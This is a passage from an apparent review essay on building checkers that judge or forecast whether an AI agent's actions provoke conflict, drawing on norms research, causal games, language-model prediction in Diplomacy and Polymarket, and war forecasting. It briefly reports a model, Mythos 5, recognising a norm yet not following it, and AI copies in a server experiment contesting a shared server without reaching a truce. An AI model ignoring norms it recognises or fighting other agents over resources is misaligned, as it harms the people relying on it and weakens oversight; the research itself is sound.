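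The first two steps are harder than they look. If the firm also resells the rival's products, its role is different and the customers may be off limits. Wray and colleagues note that rules seldom state where they apply. "Do not pass on the right" makes sense only where people drive on the right. The checker may also lack a relevant fact, such as where the agent got the addresses, and must find it out before deciding.

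Written and unwritten norms can also conflict, as on a road with a 65 mph limit where everybody drives at 75. If the firms in this trade have an unspoken custom of leaving one another's customers alone, the email would be inappropriate and might well anger the rival. But the custom protects the firms at their customers' expense, and competition law in many countries forbids firms to agree to it. A checker that enforced the custom would help the firms act as a cartel.

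### How well machines recognise norms

Filters for offensive language can misjudge posts when they don't account for how a community uses words. Leibo and colleagues cite research in which automated filters and human moderators both flagged posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts. In other research, posts by drag queens often received high toxicity scores because they contained insults that the community uses playfully.

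They attribute many such mistakes to missing context. A chatbot usually does not know who the user is, or whether it is talking to one person or a crowd. Developers therefore choose defaults that suit the least forgiving audience, which makes the chatbot bland. More context should help, but details such as race and age are private, and a model that uses them can learn to discriminate.

People who broadly agree about values can still disagree about which action is appropriate. A study of more than 40 million decisions about hypothetical self-driving cars found that people broadly agreed on saving more lives and younger lives. But cultures differed in how strongly they held each preference, so they could disagree about whether to save one young person or three older people.

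An agent can also learn local norms by watching who gets criticised and for what. Children do this by the age of two or three, sometimes after seeing a behaviour once. In 2023, Vinitsky and colleagues trained a classifier of acceptable behaviour on records of sanctions, as Leibo and colleagues describe. This method creates a bandwagon effect, because the more people sanction a behaviour, the more evidence a learner has that it is wrong, and the more likely the learner is to sanction it too.

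A newcomer may not recognise the sanctions. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with an Inuit community in northern Canada, misunderstood repeated warnings against displaying emotion in public. Her hosts had to express their disapproval more and more strongly before she noticed. An AI agent that looked only for open complaints would likewise miss disapproval in any community that shows it by going quiet.

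What people say about their norms can also be misleading, because they usually mention only their first choice. In one of Leibo and colleagues' examples, a man belongs to four groups. Two of them rank three options in the order 1, 2, 3, and the other two rank them 3, 2, 1. If he hears only first choices, he learns that options 1 and 3 are customary and never hears of option 2, so he takes one of the extremes. Option 2 may be the compromise, so this bias is a problem for a checker meant to prevent conflict.

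A model may recognise a norm and still not follow it, as Mythos 5 did in the simulations after the UK AISI incident. This is a reason to have a separate checker judge whether an action is customary and appropriate before the agent takes it.

### Customs that cause fights

The Turkana, nomadic herders in north-west Kenya, periodically raid other groups for cattle and expect their warriors to fight bravely. The anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd told Turkana participants stories about a warrior who had not contributed to the fighting. Participants were more likely to endorse punishments, such as refusing to lend him an animal or let him marry their daughter, if he was a coward than if he lacked skill. A checker that applied Turkana norms would rate joining the raid as appropriate and running away as inappropriate.

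Feuds and honour codes can create the same problem. If custom requires a family to avenge every killing, each family considers its own revenge killings appropriate, and the feud continues.

A custom can also fail to prevent a fight even when it doesn't require violence. Suppose custom gives the senior partner three quarters, and A is the senior partner. A's demand for 75 units is then appropriate, but a low-cost B would still rather fight, which is worth 40 units to it, than accept 25. B would give way only if the community's disapproval of fighting reduced that payoff by more than 15 units.

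Leibo and colleagues accept that appropriate does not mean good, and note that people once considered slavery appropriate. But custom can limit retaliation as well as require it. Medieval Iceland had courts but no central authority to enforce their judgments. Instead, the injured party had the right to collect a fine from the offender, and could sell that right to someone better able to enforce it.

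A defender could add that the Turkana example considers only the raiders' norms, although the people who lose their cattle surely object. Counting both groups would make the raid inappropriate, but only if the checker can find a standard that applies to both.

### Communities with clashing customs

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* that such a standard need not consist of shared values. They expect deep disagreements to persist however long people discuss them, and they compare society to a patchwork quilt, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Friction arises where different communities meet. For example, a religious baker may refuse to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and both the baker and the couple can point to a community that supports them. A checker would then reach opposite verdicts depending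 on which community it identified in the first step.

They answer that people who disagree about substance often accept the same procedures for handling the disagreement, such as courts, negotiation and legislatures. A checker could ask whether an action uses one of these procedures. Suing the baker would pass and smashing the shop window would fail, whichever side one takes in the dispute over the cake.

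Leibo and colleagues propose four principles for designing AI on this basis:

- Give the system rich information about its setting.
- Let communities adapt the norms it follows, within limits set by the wider society.
- Keep updating it from approval and disapproval.
- Divide authority over its norms among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

These principles would help most where working procedures already exist. In Anthropic's server experiment, the competing copies had learned the same norms from the same training, but copies of the older models still usually failed to reach a truce. No established procedure existed for dividing a server among AI agents with incompatible orders.

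### Situations that no custom covers

People usually act appropriately out of habit. Leibo and colleagues (2026) note that this helps explain why people struggle in unfamiliar surroundings and when norms conflict. In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2025) examined what an AI agent would need to know in such cases. They simulated an autonomous ship in two kinds of emergency, with 1,000 runs of each.

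In one scenario, a ship under urgent orders to return to port discovers 20 nautical miles out that a sailor has fallen overboard. The sailor is 5 to 15 miles back, and the ship has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles and still reach port. A policy that weighed the rescue against the orders struck a reasonable balance overall, but it sometimes abandoned a sailor whom the ship had already spotted. That violates a widely held norm that rescue becomes a duty once the person is in sight. A policy that never abandoned a spotted sailor achieved nearly the same results.

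In the other emergency, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the autonomous ship can help only one. Its duty to protect shipping applies equally to all four, so that duty gives no basis for choosing among them. The ship avoided the most ransom when it combined each vessel's ransom value with the chance of arriving in time. This worked better than going to the nearest or most valuable vessel, but it required a forecast. Jones and colleagues did not test whether people would agree with the ship's choices.

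Defenders of the appropriateness approach can accept this result, since their theory allows for deliberation when a situation is strange and the stakes are high. A checker could follow custom in routine cases and use forecasts in the rest. But it would have to recognise which cases are routine, and an unfamiliar danger may look like an ordinary request.

### Reforms that look inappropriate at first

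In 1960, Black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a lunch counter that served only white customers and refused to leave. The sit-in was inappropriate by local custom and provoked hostility. A checker that enforced the custom would have rejected the sit-in. Large numbers of AI agents that always followed custom would also reinforce precedent, making bad customs harder to change.

Leibo and colleagues reply that appropriateness is not always conservative, because people also demand reform by appealing to what a citizen or a believer ought to do. Customs can also change quickly. In one experiment, a minority that held to a new convention converted the whole group once it made up about 25% of the members. Laws can change opinion too. American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, so researchers could show that legalisation itself changed attitudes.

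A checker could therefore approve a petition or a court case against a custom, even a popular one. The students' protest is harder to approve because they broke the local rules on purpose. The checker would have to rank a wider norm of equal treatment above the local one, and what most people in town did could not justify that ranking.

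## What a checker that forecasts conflict would need to know

Tests based on acts, blame, rules or custom all allow some actions that foreseeably lead to a fight. A list of hostile acts allows A to build its missile shield even when B is certain to attack because of it. A rule that treats any demand below 60 as safe allows a demand of 55 even when A has learned that B would lose only 2 units by fighting. Custom allows a senior partner to demand three quarters from someone who would rather fight. A test based on what each side ended up with would flag all these cases, but only after the fight.

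The remaining proposal is to apply that test earlier, to a forecast of the result. This is the most direct way to have fewer conflicts.

A checker that only forecasts conflict would stop people from doing things they are entitled to do if others would respond with violence. If a bully threatened to shoot a woman for leaving her house, the checker would keep her indoors. A defender of such a checker could exempt actions that the actor has a right to take, but would then need an account of those rights, which the test of blame also lacked.

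### Responses and results

The forecast has two ingredients: how likely each response is, and how likely conflict is after that response. If $a$ is the proposed action and $r$ stands for a possible response, then

$$\Pr(\text{conflict} \mid a) = \sum_r \Pr(r \mid a)\,\Pr(\text{conflict} \mid a, r)$$

When A demands 75 units, B fights with probability 0.4 and accepts with probability 0.6. There is a fight only in the first case, so the probability of a fight is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.4$.

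Usually a response does not settle the matter. Take the sales agent that wants to email a discount offer to a rival's customers, with some invented numbers:

| Rival's response | Chance of this response | Chance of a costly dispute after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the email | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Threatens to sue | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Cuts its prices | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The risk is the sum of the products, 0.15. If the agent took the addresses from a stolen file, the rival would be more likely to threaten a lawsuit and less likely to drop it, so both inputs would change.

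Ni and colleagues split their predictions in the same way. In Diplomacy, the rules determine what happens once everyone's orders are known, so only the orders are uncertain, and language models predicted much worse when they had to guess them. In their other test case, the betting market Polymarket, the result is uncertain even when the model knows every trader's order, because the records omit the offers waiting to be filled and the same trade can move the price by different amounts depending on those offers. In most disputes, too, the result is uncertain even when everyone's actions are known.

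### Why past moves are not enough

To estimate the chance of each response, the checker needs to know the other actors' policies, or strategies, including how they would respond in situations that have never come up. Suppose B has accepted ten demands for 55 units. Either type of B would have accepted them, so A learns nothing from this record about how B would respond to a demand for 75.

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into a test based on a strategy game. It gives language models the history and each civilisation's current course of action, such as whether it is preparing for war. Outside a game, a checker has to infer such plans.

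Even a long record that covers the right situations can mislead. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, give an example from deterrence. A state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and can send its adversary an explicit or a vague threat of retaliation. In one equilibrium, strong states send explicit threats and weak states send vague ones. The adversary ignores the wording and attacks only weak states.

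In the records from this equilibrium, an attack would never follow an explicit threat and would always follow a vague one. A checker that relied on these records would recommend explicit threats to everyone. But if allies forced every state to send an explicit threat, the adversary would still attack the weak half. The average payoff of a state that sends an explicit threat is 1 in the records, but 0 when allies force every state to send one.

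The standard correction is to estimate the risk separately for strong and weak states and weight each by how common it is:

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$$

Here the records cannot supply the 1, because no weak state ever sent an explicit threat. It comes from knowing the adversary's policy.

A could make the same mistake about its own demands. If it had asked for 75 only when its spies reported that B's cost was high, its records would show few fights, but A could not learn from them what happens when it demands 75 without such a report.

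Li and colleagues measured how well language models predict the effects of a deliberate change. They saved games partway through, changed one thing, such as a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to another, and compared what followed with an unedited copy. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities such as wealth and military strength in unedited games. But when the models estimated how much an edit would change those quantities, all eleven had larger errors in the main setting than if they had predicted no effect. They also shifted their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, which should have made almost no difference, as for real ones. A checker with this fault might flag a harmless change of wording.

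### Causal games

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops a tool for such questions, called a causal game. A causal game is a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs, in which arrows show what causes what. It leaves each actor's policy open and adds an assumption about how actors choose policies, for example that each chooses the best response to the others' policies.

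In their main example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A job is worth 5 to the worker. University costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. An automated hiring system sees only the worker's education, and the firm wants to hire only hard workers. Three similar questions have different answers:

- If an observer sees the worker go to university, the worker's expected payoff is 3.5 or 4.
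- If someone forces the worker to go and the hiring system does not know, the payoff can be as low as −1.5.
- If a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows this, a degree reveals nothing about the worker. The system hires everyone, and the average payoff is 4.25.

Some of the answers are not single numbers, because the game has several equilibria.

A conflict checker would need to know whether a change is secret. B may choose a different policy if it knows that a checker now approves A's demands, but otherwise its policy stays as it was. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) points out that earlier work assumed a change was visible either to all the actors or to none. In practice, some of A's rivals may know about the checker while others do not.

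Hammond and colleagues also modelled a UK regulator's proposal to ban home insurers from charging new customers less than renewing ones. In the model, two firms charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244. After the ban, one charges everybody £288 and the other £250, which leaves customers £28.88 worse off on average. Many customers never switch, so the firms earn more by overcharging them than by competing for the rest. A forecast that held the firms' pricing policies fixed would miss this loss. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching, both firms charge £224 and customers are £20 better off than without the ban.

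Even this simplified model requires a user to specify the actors, their payoffs, what each can observe and how each chooses a policy. The framework also assumes that everyone knows the probabilities in the game, which real rivals seldom do.

### Compared with what?

The insurance package makes customers £20 better off than no rule, but £48.88 better off than the ban alone. The verdict on A's demand depends even more on the baseline action, the alternative with which the checker compares it. Suppose that if A says nothing, B tries to take the whole sum and a fight follows half the time:

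| A's action | Chance of a fight | Compared with demanding 55 | Compared with silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 75 | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Demand 55 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stay silent | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

Demanding 75 therefore adds 0.4 to the risk compared with demanding 55, or lowers it by 0.1 compared with silence. If the baseline is silence, the checker would credit A with reducing the risk, although A could have removed it altogether by demanding 55. If the baseline is always the safest option, A has to give up any gain that carries more risk. Using A's normal behaviour as the baseline would favour aggressive agents, because a threat looks like an improvement for an agent that usually attacks.

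A checker that can block actions also has to forecast what happens when it blocks them, even if its developer tries to avoid the choice by setting a fixed limit, such as a 0.3 chance of a fight. Suppose 55 is not an option, and A can only demand 75 or stay silent. The checker would block the demand because its risk is 0.4, leaving A silent, with a risk of 0.5.

The same choice arises when investigators ask afterwards what difference an action made. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) usually compares an alternative with the action the agent took, but notes that any valid action could serve as the reference. In one simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant fail to cure a patient with sepsis. The paper estimates that a different treatment at step 10 would have had an 82% chance of success. It attributes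 about 46% of that effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition.

A similar split could show whether A caused trouble mainly by provoking B or by, say, damaging a server they share. But Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that observations alone cannot establish what would have happened otherwise. Different causal models can fit the same records and imply different answers, so the investigators need further assumptions.

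### How far ahead to look

The verdict also depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the checker looks. Suppose B makes a demand and A can stand firm or yield. Standing firm carries a 0.4 chance of a fight now and none later. Yielding carries no risk now, but it encourages B to come back, with a 0.3 chance of a fight in each of two later rounds. The chance of at least one fight after yielding is

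$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.51$$

A checker that evaluates only the present round recommends yielding. Adding the next round doesn't change the recommendation, because 0.3 is still less than 0.4, but evaluating all three rounds changes it to standing firm.

Looking further ahead could reverse the result again. If standing firm leaves B resentful and adds a 0.2 chance of a fight in each of two further rounds, the total risk of standing firm is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.616$, which is more than 0.51. Ni and colleagues let the model's builder choose the horizon, and they used one hour for the betting market. For a dispute, a contract's end date or the length of the agent's task might be a sensible horizon, although resentment can outlast both.

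A longer horizon also makes the forecast less reliable. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that errors can accumulate as a model predicts further ahead, and that an agent searching for good plans tends to pick those the model overrates. Both problems affect any guardrail built on a world model.

### Whose conflict, how severe and how likely

A checker would need to know whose conflicts to count. Suppose a high-cost B accepts the demand of 75 but then attacks a third party, C, half the time to recover its loss. The risk is 0.4 if the checker counts only fights between A and B, but $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$ if it also counts fights with C.

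**How to weigh severity.** If the checker measures only the chance of conflict, a lawsuit counts as much as a war. It could instead multiply the chance of each kind of conflict by a severity score, but then the ranking depends on the scores. On the scale that Rivera and colleagues used for their war games, violent escalation scores 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A 5% chance of nuclear escalation would count as 3, and a 12% chance of violent escalation as 3.36. Many people would object to a checker that rated the nuclear risk as less serious.

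**When to block.** The probability of a fight at which the checker blocks an action depends on whose interests it serves. A prefers to demand 75 whenever it puts the chance of a fight below $4/7$. A checker designed to maximise the two sides' combined payoff would accept no risk of a fight, because a demand of 55 avoids it.

A low limit on the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk if the agent takes many actions. If the checker allows any action with a 1% risk of conflict and the agent takes 100 such actions, the chance of at least one conflict is about 63%, assuming the risks are independent.

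### One formal attempt

*Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) defines a possible conflict from the viewpoint of a single self-driving car. Conflict here means incompatible goals, which need not lead to a collision. For example, car A is approaching an obstacle, and its goal is to move into the left lane, where car B is coming up from behind. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its laser sensor indicates that B is slow. A therefore keeps track of several possible worlds, each consistent with some of its evidence.

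A first finds the most valuable set of goals it could achieve in all of these worlds if B helped. It then considers what B might do to achieve its own goals. Roughly, A believes it is in a possible conflict if, for every plan that would secure A's goals with B's help, B may, in some possible world, pursue its own goals in a way that prevents both cars from succeeding.

In one version of the example, A wants to pull out behind B if B is fast and ahead of B if B is slow. No single plan suits both worlds, so A believes a conflict is possible. If B reports that it is fast and A trusts the report, A can rule out the worlds in which B is slow and wait for B to pass. If sharing observations is not enough, the cars share their plans and then their goals. As a last resort, they negotiate which goals to give up.

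The definition requires no minimum probability, so one bad world is enough to make a conflict possible. In the demand example, A would see a possible conflict in asking for 75 even if it thought the chance of a low-cost B was one in a thousand. This is reasonable when the cars can settle the question with a quick message, but a checker that blocked every such action would stop a lot of harmless activity.

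Someone still has to assign values to combinations of goals, and Damm and colleagues say these values must reflect ethics and the law. They also treat all cars other than A and B as part of the environment, so a conflict that A causes between B and a third car counts only if it affects A's or B's goals. Finally, A works out B's choices from A's own information about the road. If B has not seen the obstacle and does not expect A to change lanes, B may act on beliefs that A's analysis leaves out.

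## Can other actors' responses be foreseen?

A checker that forecasts conflict has to estimate how likely each response by the other actors is. Whether it can do this is partly an empirical question. Ni and colleagues tested it by measuring how much worse language models predict when they do not know what the other actors will do.

### Predicting with and without the other players' orders

Ni and colleagues started with 33,279 online Diplomacy games between people. They replayed each game with a program that applies the rules, and kept the 99.7% that it reproduced exactly. The program can therefore work out what would have happened if a player had given different orders. The seven-player games supplied about 940,000 transitions from one board to the next. The researchers also made about a million one-hour transitions from 79 million orders on Polymarket, a betting market.

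Each model had to predict the next board or the market price an hour later. In one condition it received every actor's recorded orders, and in the other it received only those of one actor, the agent. The researchers prompted GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna without further training. They also fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, on 20,000 examples from each setting.

The strictest score counts a Diplomacy prediction as correct only if the whole board is right. The table gives the percentage of correct boards, first for all phases of the game and then for movement phases, in which armies can block, support or dislodge one another. The last row shows the results of a simple rule that assumes every known order succeeds and all other units stay put.

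| | All phases, all orders known | All phases, own orders only | Movement, all orders known | Movement, own orders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.1 | 20.8 | 30.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Simple rule | 51.1 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 1.9 |

Without the other players' orders, Qwen3-8B did no better in movement phases than the simple rule.

Additional training helped much more when the input included all the orders. With all the orders, Qwen3-8B predicted 93.8% of boards exactly after 320,000 examples, and 87.7% in movement phases. With only the agent's orders, its overall score rose only from 20.8% to 24.4%, and its score in movement phases hardly changed, from 1.8% to 1.9%. The model had learned almost completely how the game works, but still could not predict what people would do in it. Model size made little difference. With 20,000 examples and only the agent's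 orders, a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 20.5%, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter model. Longer histories did not help in movement phases either, where every model tested stayed below 2% even with up to ten previous phases in the input.

Predicting the exact board is a hard test, because the model has to guess many secret orders at once. If its errors were independent, a model that guessed each of 20 orders correctly 90% of the time would get all 20 right only 12% of the time. A conflict checker could predict something easier, such as whether B will attack.

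Ni and colleagues also had models predict the other players' orders one by one. Qwen3-8B got 30.7% of them right, compared with 22.6% for always guessing a unit's most frequent order. DipNet, a program that learned to play from far more human games, got 45.9%. So people's orders are partly predictable, but even DipNet got more than half of them wrong.

The gap was smaller on Polymarket. Qwen3-8B correctly predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same 65.5% of the time when given every order in the coming hour, and 60.2% when given only the agent's. When the agent placed a large order, which can move the price by itself, giving Qwen3-1.7B the other orders improved its accuracy by only about one percentage point, compared with about 22 points when the agent did nothing. A checker may therefore do reasonably well when the agent's own action largely determines the result, such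 as deleting a shared file. A demand is harder to check because the result depends on the reply.

### Several steps ahead, and actions never taken

A checker usually needs to look more than one step ahead. When Qwen3-8B predicted five Diplomacy phases in a row, using each predicted board as the starting point for the next, its errors accumulated. On a more lenient score that checks each unit separately, it reached 94.1% on the fifth board when given everyone's orders at each step, but 55.4% when given only the agent's. With only the agent's orders, no model predicted any fifth board exactly.

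A checker also has to compare the proposed action with untried alternatives. Ni and colleagues replaced the agent's orders, kept everyone else's the same, and asked whether the next board would differ. Where it would not, Qwen3-8B still predicted a change 59.6% of the time when given only the agent's orders, and 29.4% of the time when given everyone's.

These false changes arise partly because the model has to guess the missing orders, and its guesses may differ between the original action and the alternative. A checker that compared A's demand for 75 with a demand for 55 could make the same mistake by assuming a warlike B in one case and a timid B in the other, then attributing the whole difference in outcome to the demand.

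The GPT-6 models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-6-Sol predicted false changes in 40.4% of cases when it knew only the agent's orders, and in 83.3% when it knew everyone's. One reason is that its answers to the same prompt vary. When the researchers repeated 17 prompts, it was consistent on only three.

Errors of this kind can make a plan look safer than it is. In another experiment, an agent played ten phases against six opponents controlled by DipNet. It succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres, the territories that support armies, as it started with:

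- When the agent played in the real game, it succeeded 65.0% of the time.
- When it played inside Qwen3-8B, which had to imagine the opponents' moves, it succeeded 82.8% of the time.
- When the researchers replayed the agent's orders from those imagined games in the real game, only 42.2% succeeded.

If Qwen3-8B received the opponents' orders, 55.6% of the plans succeeded inside the model and 50.6% in the real game.

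Giving the agent more candidate moves did not solve the problem. When a version of Qwen3-1.7B was given the opponents' orders, it could pick from ten candidates almost as well as the program that applies the rules. Without those orders, the agent gained almost nothing from having more candidates, although the gain the model predicted kept growing.

### How far the Diplomacy result carries over

Diplomacy players give their orders at the same time, so nobody can respond to an order before it takes effect. These tests therefore measure how well a model guesses hidden simultaneous choices. Predicting B's answer to a demand could be easier, because B has read the demand and has fewer options.

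The opponents in the planning experiment also followed a fixed policy. People, or agents that learn during a dispute, might change their behaviour once they notice what the agent is doing, which would make them harder to predict.

The main Diplomacy data came from games without negotiation, but Ni and colleagues also tested games in which players exchanged messages. Showing Qwen3-1.7B the agent's messages changed its score from 18.3% to 18.2% and improved its predictions of the other players' orders by only about one percentage point. But 44% of these samples contained no messages, so the test may understate how much messages help prediction.

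Stronger models might also do better, since the GPT-6 models ran with low reasoning effort and only the small models were trained on the game records. But the results for model size and training data don't suggest that the gap will close by itself.

### Why wars may be unpredictable in principle

Even a much better model might fail, according to an argument by the political scientist Erik Gartzke. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, starts from Fearon's view that rational states fight mainly because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. He then reasons as follows:

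1. If each side knew the least the other would accept, they would settle.
2. A war therefore requires at least one side to misjudge the other.
3. A rational side has already used every available clue in deciding what to demand, so no available clue can explain its mistake.
4. An outside observer who has only the same clues cannot predict the mistake either.

The "error term" of the title is the part of the data that a statistical model leaves unexplained. Gartzke compares a state to an archer who adjusts for everything he knows about the wind and the bow. The arrow still lands a little off target, in a direction he can't predict, because he would already have corrected for any error he could foresee.

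In the demand example, A knowingly accepts a 0.4 chance of a fight when it demands 75. A checker with the same information as A can calculate this probability but cannot tell whether this particular demand will start a fight.

Now suppose a reliable report about B's cost reaches both A and the checker. If the cost is low, both know that a demand for 75 would cause a fight, so A demands 55 instead. If the cost is high, A demands 75 and B accepts. Neither case leads to a fight, because the information that would let the checker predict one also lets A avoid it.

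A less reliable report has a similar effect. Suppose the report raises the probability of a high cost from 0.6 to 0.8 in 60% of cases and lowers it to 0.3 in the rest. If the probability falls, A does better to demand 55, and there is no fight. If it rises, A demands 75 and the chance of a fight is 0.2. The overall chance of a fight falls from 0.4 to $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$.

A demands 75 only when it thinks the chance of a fight is below $4/7$, so an observer with A's information can never be more than about 57% sure that A is about to cause a fight.

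Gartzke accepts that some things about war are predictable. An observer can identify pairs of states that have no dispute or no means of fighting, and may also be good at predicting crises, but cannot tell which crises will become wars.

The argument depends on uncertainty being the main cause of war. If each side is more likely to win by striking first, they may fight even when both are fully informed, and an observer could foresee the war. Gartzke replies that wars caused by such commitment problems should be rare, because they would tend to be so long and damaging that states would try hard to avoid them. He acknowledges that commitment problems seem to matter more in civil wars.

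The argument also requires that states' beliefs be right on average. If leaders keep making the same mistake, an observer who notices it can predict better than they can. This exception could matter for language models, which may have habits that opponents or a checker can learn. In Payne's war games, for instance, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 usually kept its promises of restraint.

### A mistake in the proof

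Gartzke supported the argument with a numerical example in which two states again divide 100 dollars, each with an even chance of winning a fight. Fighting costs A 20 dollars, and B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum $C$, which is no more than 50. He calculated that A's best demand would lead to war exactly half the time, and compared explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads.

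Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected this result, because the calculation had left out A's own cost of fighting. If A demands $d$, B fights when its cost is less than $d - 50$, which has probability $(d - 50)/C$. A fight is worth 30 dollars to A, so its expected payoff is

$$U_A(d) = \frac{d - 50}{C} \times 30 + \left(1 - \frac{d - 50}{C}\right) \times d$$

This is highest when $d = 40 + C/2$, and the chance of war is then

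$$\Pr(\text{war}) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{10}{C}$$

If $C$ is 50, A demands 65 dollars and the chance of war is 0.3. If $C$ is 40, A demands 60 dollars and the chance is 0.25. If $C$ is 20 or less, A demands 50 dollars and there is no war.

The correction makes the theory harder to test. Gartzke had suggested that researchers could collect many crises and check whether about half led to war. But the corrected chance of war depends on A's cost and on how B's possible costs are distributed. Both are hard to measure, so researchers do not know what share of crises to expect to lead to war.

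The central argument still holds, since an observer with A's information has only a probability. But the comparison with a coin was misleading. If the chance of war is 0.3, someone who always predicts peace will be right 70% of the time without understanding anything about the crisis. A forecaster's success rate means little unless one compares it with the success rate of a simple rule like this.

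### The record of armed-conflict forecasting

Researchers who forecast real wars routinely make such comparisons. It is fairly easy to predict that a war will continue, because a country with many battle deaths this month will probably have many next month too. Outbreaks in peaceful places are much harder to predict, because they are rare and there is no recent violence to base a forecast on.

The Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS) is a research project that forecasts deaths in armed conflicts. *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's contest to predict changes in violence in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. A combination of all the entries was significantly better than the average entry, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). But most of the individual models did worse than a forecast of no change, and even sophisticated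 ones tended to miss new conflicts in peaceful places.

In the project's next contest, 13 teams forecast monthly deaths from July 2024 to June 2025, giving probabilities instead of single numbers. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the entries. Some covered every country, and others covered small map squares in Africa and the Middle East. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, who have studied these hard outbreaks, took part, and one entry used early signs of tension in news reports.

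The main score measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the number of deaths that occurred, and lower is better. For a forecast of a single number, the score is simply the size of the error. These are the average scores of four simple country forecasts for 2018 to 2023:

| Simple forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.84 |
| The latest known month repeats itself | 158.16 |
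| Any of the country's past 12 months could repeat itself | 49.36 |
| Any month from any country in the past 20 years could repeat itself | 56.17 |

The best of these was only 13% better than predicting peace everywhere. Repeating the latest month's figures scored so badly mostly because the forecasts for 2023 were far too high.

PRIO reported that in February 2025, a benchmark built on data from the previous 12 months was still ahead of every model in the contest, both for countries and for map squares. But the benchmark cannot predict a new war in a country that had no deaths in those 12 months, because it gives that country no chance of having any in the next 12.

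This gives Gartzke's argument only limited support. Large wars dominate the score, and Ethiopia and Ukraine accounted for nine of the ten biggest errors in the forecast that predicted no deaths. A model could correctly warn of a small new conflict and improve its score very little. Outbreaks may also be hard to predict simply because there are few examples to learn from, since 87% of the monthly country records show no deaths. The contest also covered all countries, including peaceful ones, while Gartzke's argument is about which crises turn into wars.

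Forecasting methods are still improving. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) introduced a model designed for data with many zeros and reported more accurate forecasts of deaths. But even an accurate forecast of this type estimates only how dangerous a country is. A conflict checker would also need an estimate of how much a particular action would add to the danger.

### Acting on a probability

Optimists can accept that individual fights are unpredictable and still defend forecasting. A can tell that demanding 55 is safer than demanding 75 without knowing which B it faces, and a developer can decide whether the extra safety is worth the 6 units A gives up on average.

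Probabilities also contain information that a single prediction leaves out. Hegre and colleagues compare two forecasts with the same average of 1.2 deaths. One gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. The other gives a 40% chance of none and a 60% chance of one. An aid agency would prepare for these situations differently. They write that such forecasts can more realistically help reduce the harm from a conflict than prevent it. When PRIO published forecasts for 2026, Hegre likewise described them as best estimates that could help people decide where to send resources.

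This reply works only if the probabilities are roughly right. When a checker gives demands a 0.4 chance of leading to a fight, about 40% of them should do so. Language models can sometimes meet this standard. When Ni and colleagues gave their fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B every order on Polymarket, its average probability that a price would stay the same matched how often this happened over five minutes, an hour and a day. The GPT-6 models overestimated how often prices would stay the same. A conflict checker would have to be as accurate without knowing the other side's moves, and with far fewer examples to learn from.

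### Disclosure and inspection

Another reply is that the parties can reduce the uncertainty themselves. If B could prove what a fight would cost it, A would demand 55 from a low-cost B and 75 from a high-cost B, and both would accept. A's average payoff would rise from 61 to 67, a low-cost B would get 45 instead of 40, and a high-cost B would still get 25.

Disclosure is less attractive to B if A can demand any amount. A would then ask a low-cost B for almost 60 units, leaving B with barely more than the 40 it expects from a fight. B might also have to reveal secrets that would help A win.

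Bargaining procedures can sometimes prevent a fight without any disclosure. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) studied what any procedure could achieve if either side can always choose to fight. They found that some procedure always avoids war if the sides are uncertain only about each other's costs, but that no procedure can rule war out if their uncertainty is about the value of war more generally.

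The demand example is one of the easier cases, because only B's cost is hidden. An even split would always avoid a fight, but A would not choose it. Any procedure that always avoids a fight must give both types of B the same share, since otherwise one type would pretend to be the other. That share must be at least 40 units, or a low-cost B would fight. This leaves A with at most 60 units, so A would rather demand 75, which is worth 61 to it. Somebody else, such as the company that runs the platform, would have to impose the procedure.

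AI agents may also be easier to inspect than states. Gartzke accepts that an observer with access to private information could predict wars, but doubts that researchers will discover what governments cannot. A company that runs both A and B could read both agents' instructions. It could also test A's demand on a copy of B before delivering it to B, which nobody can do with a government.

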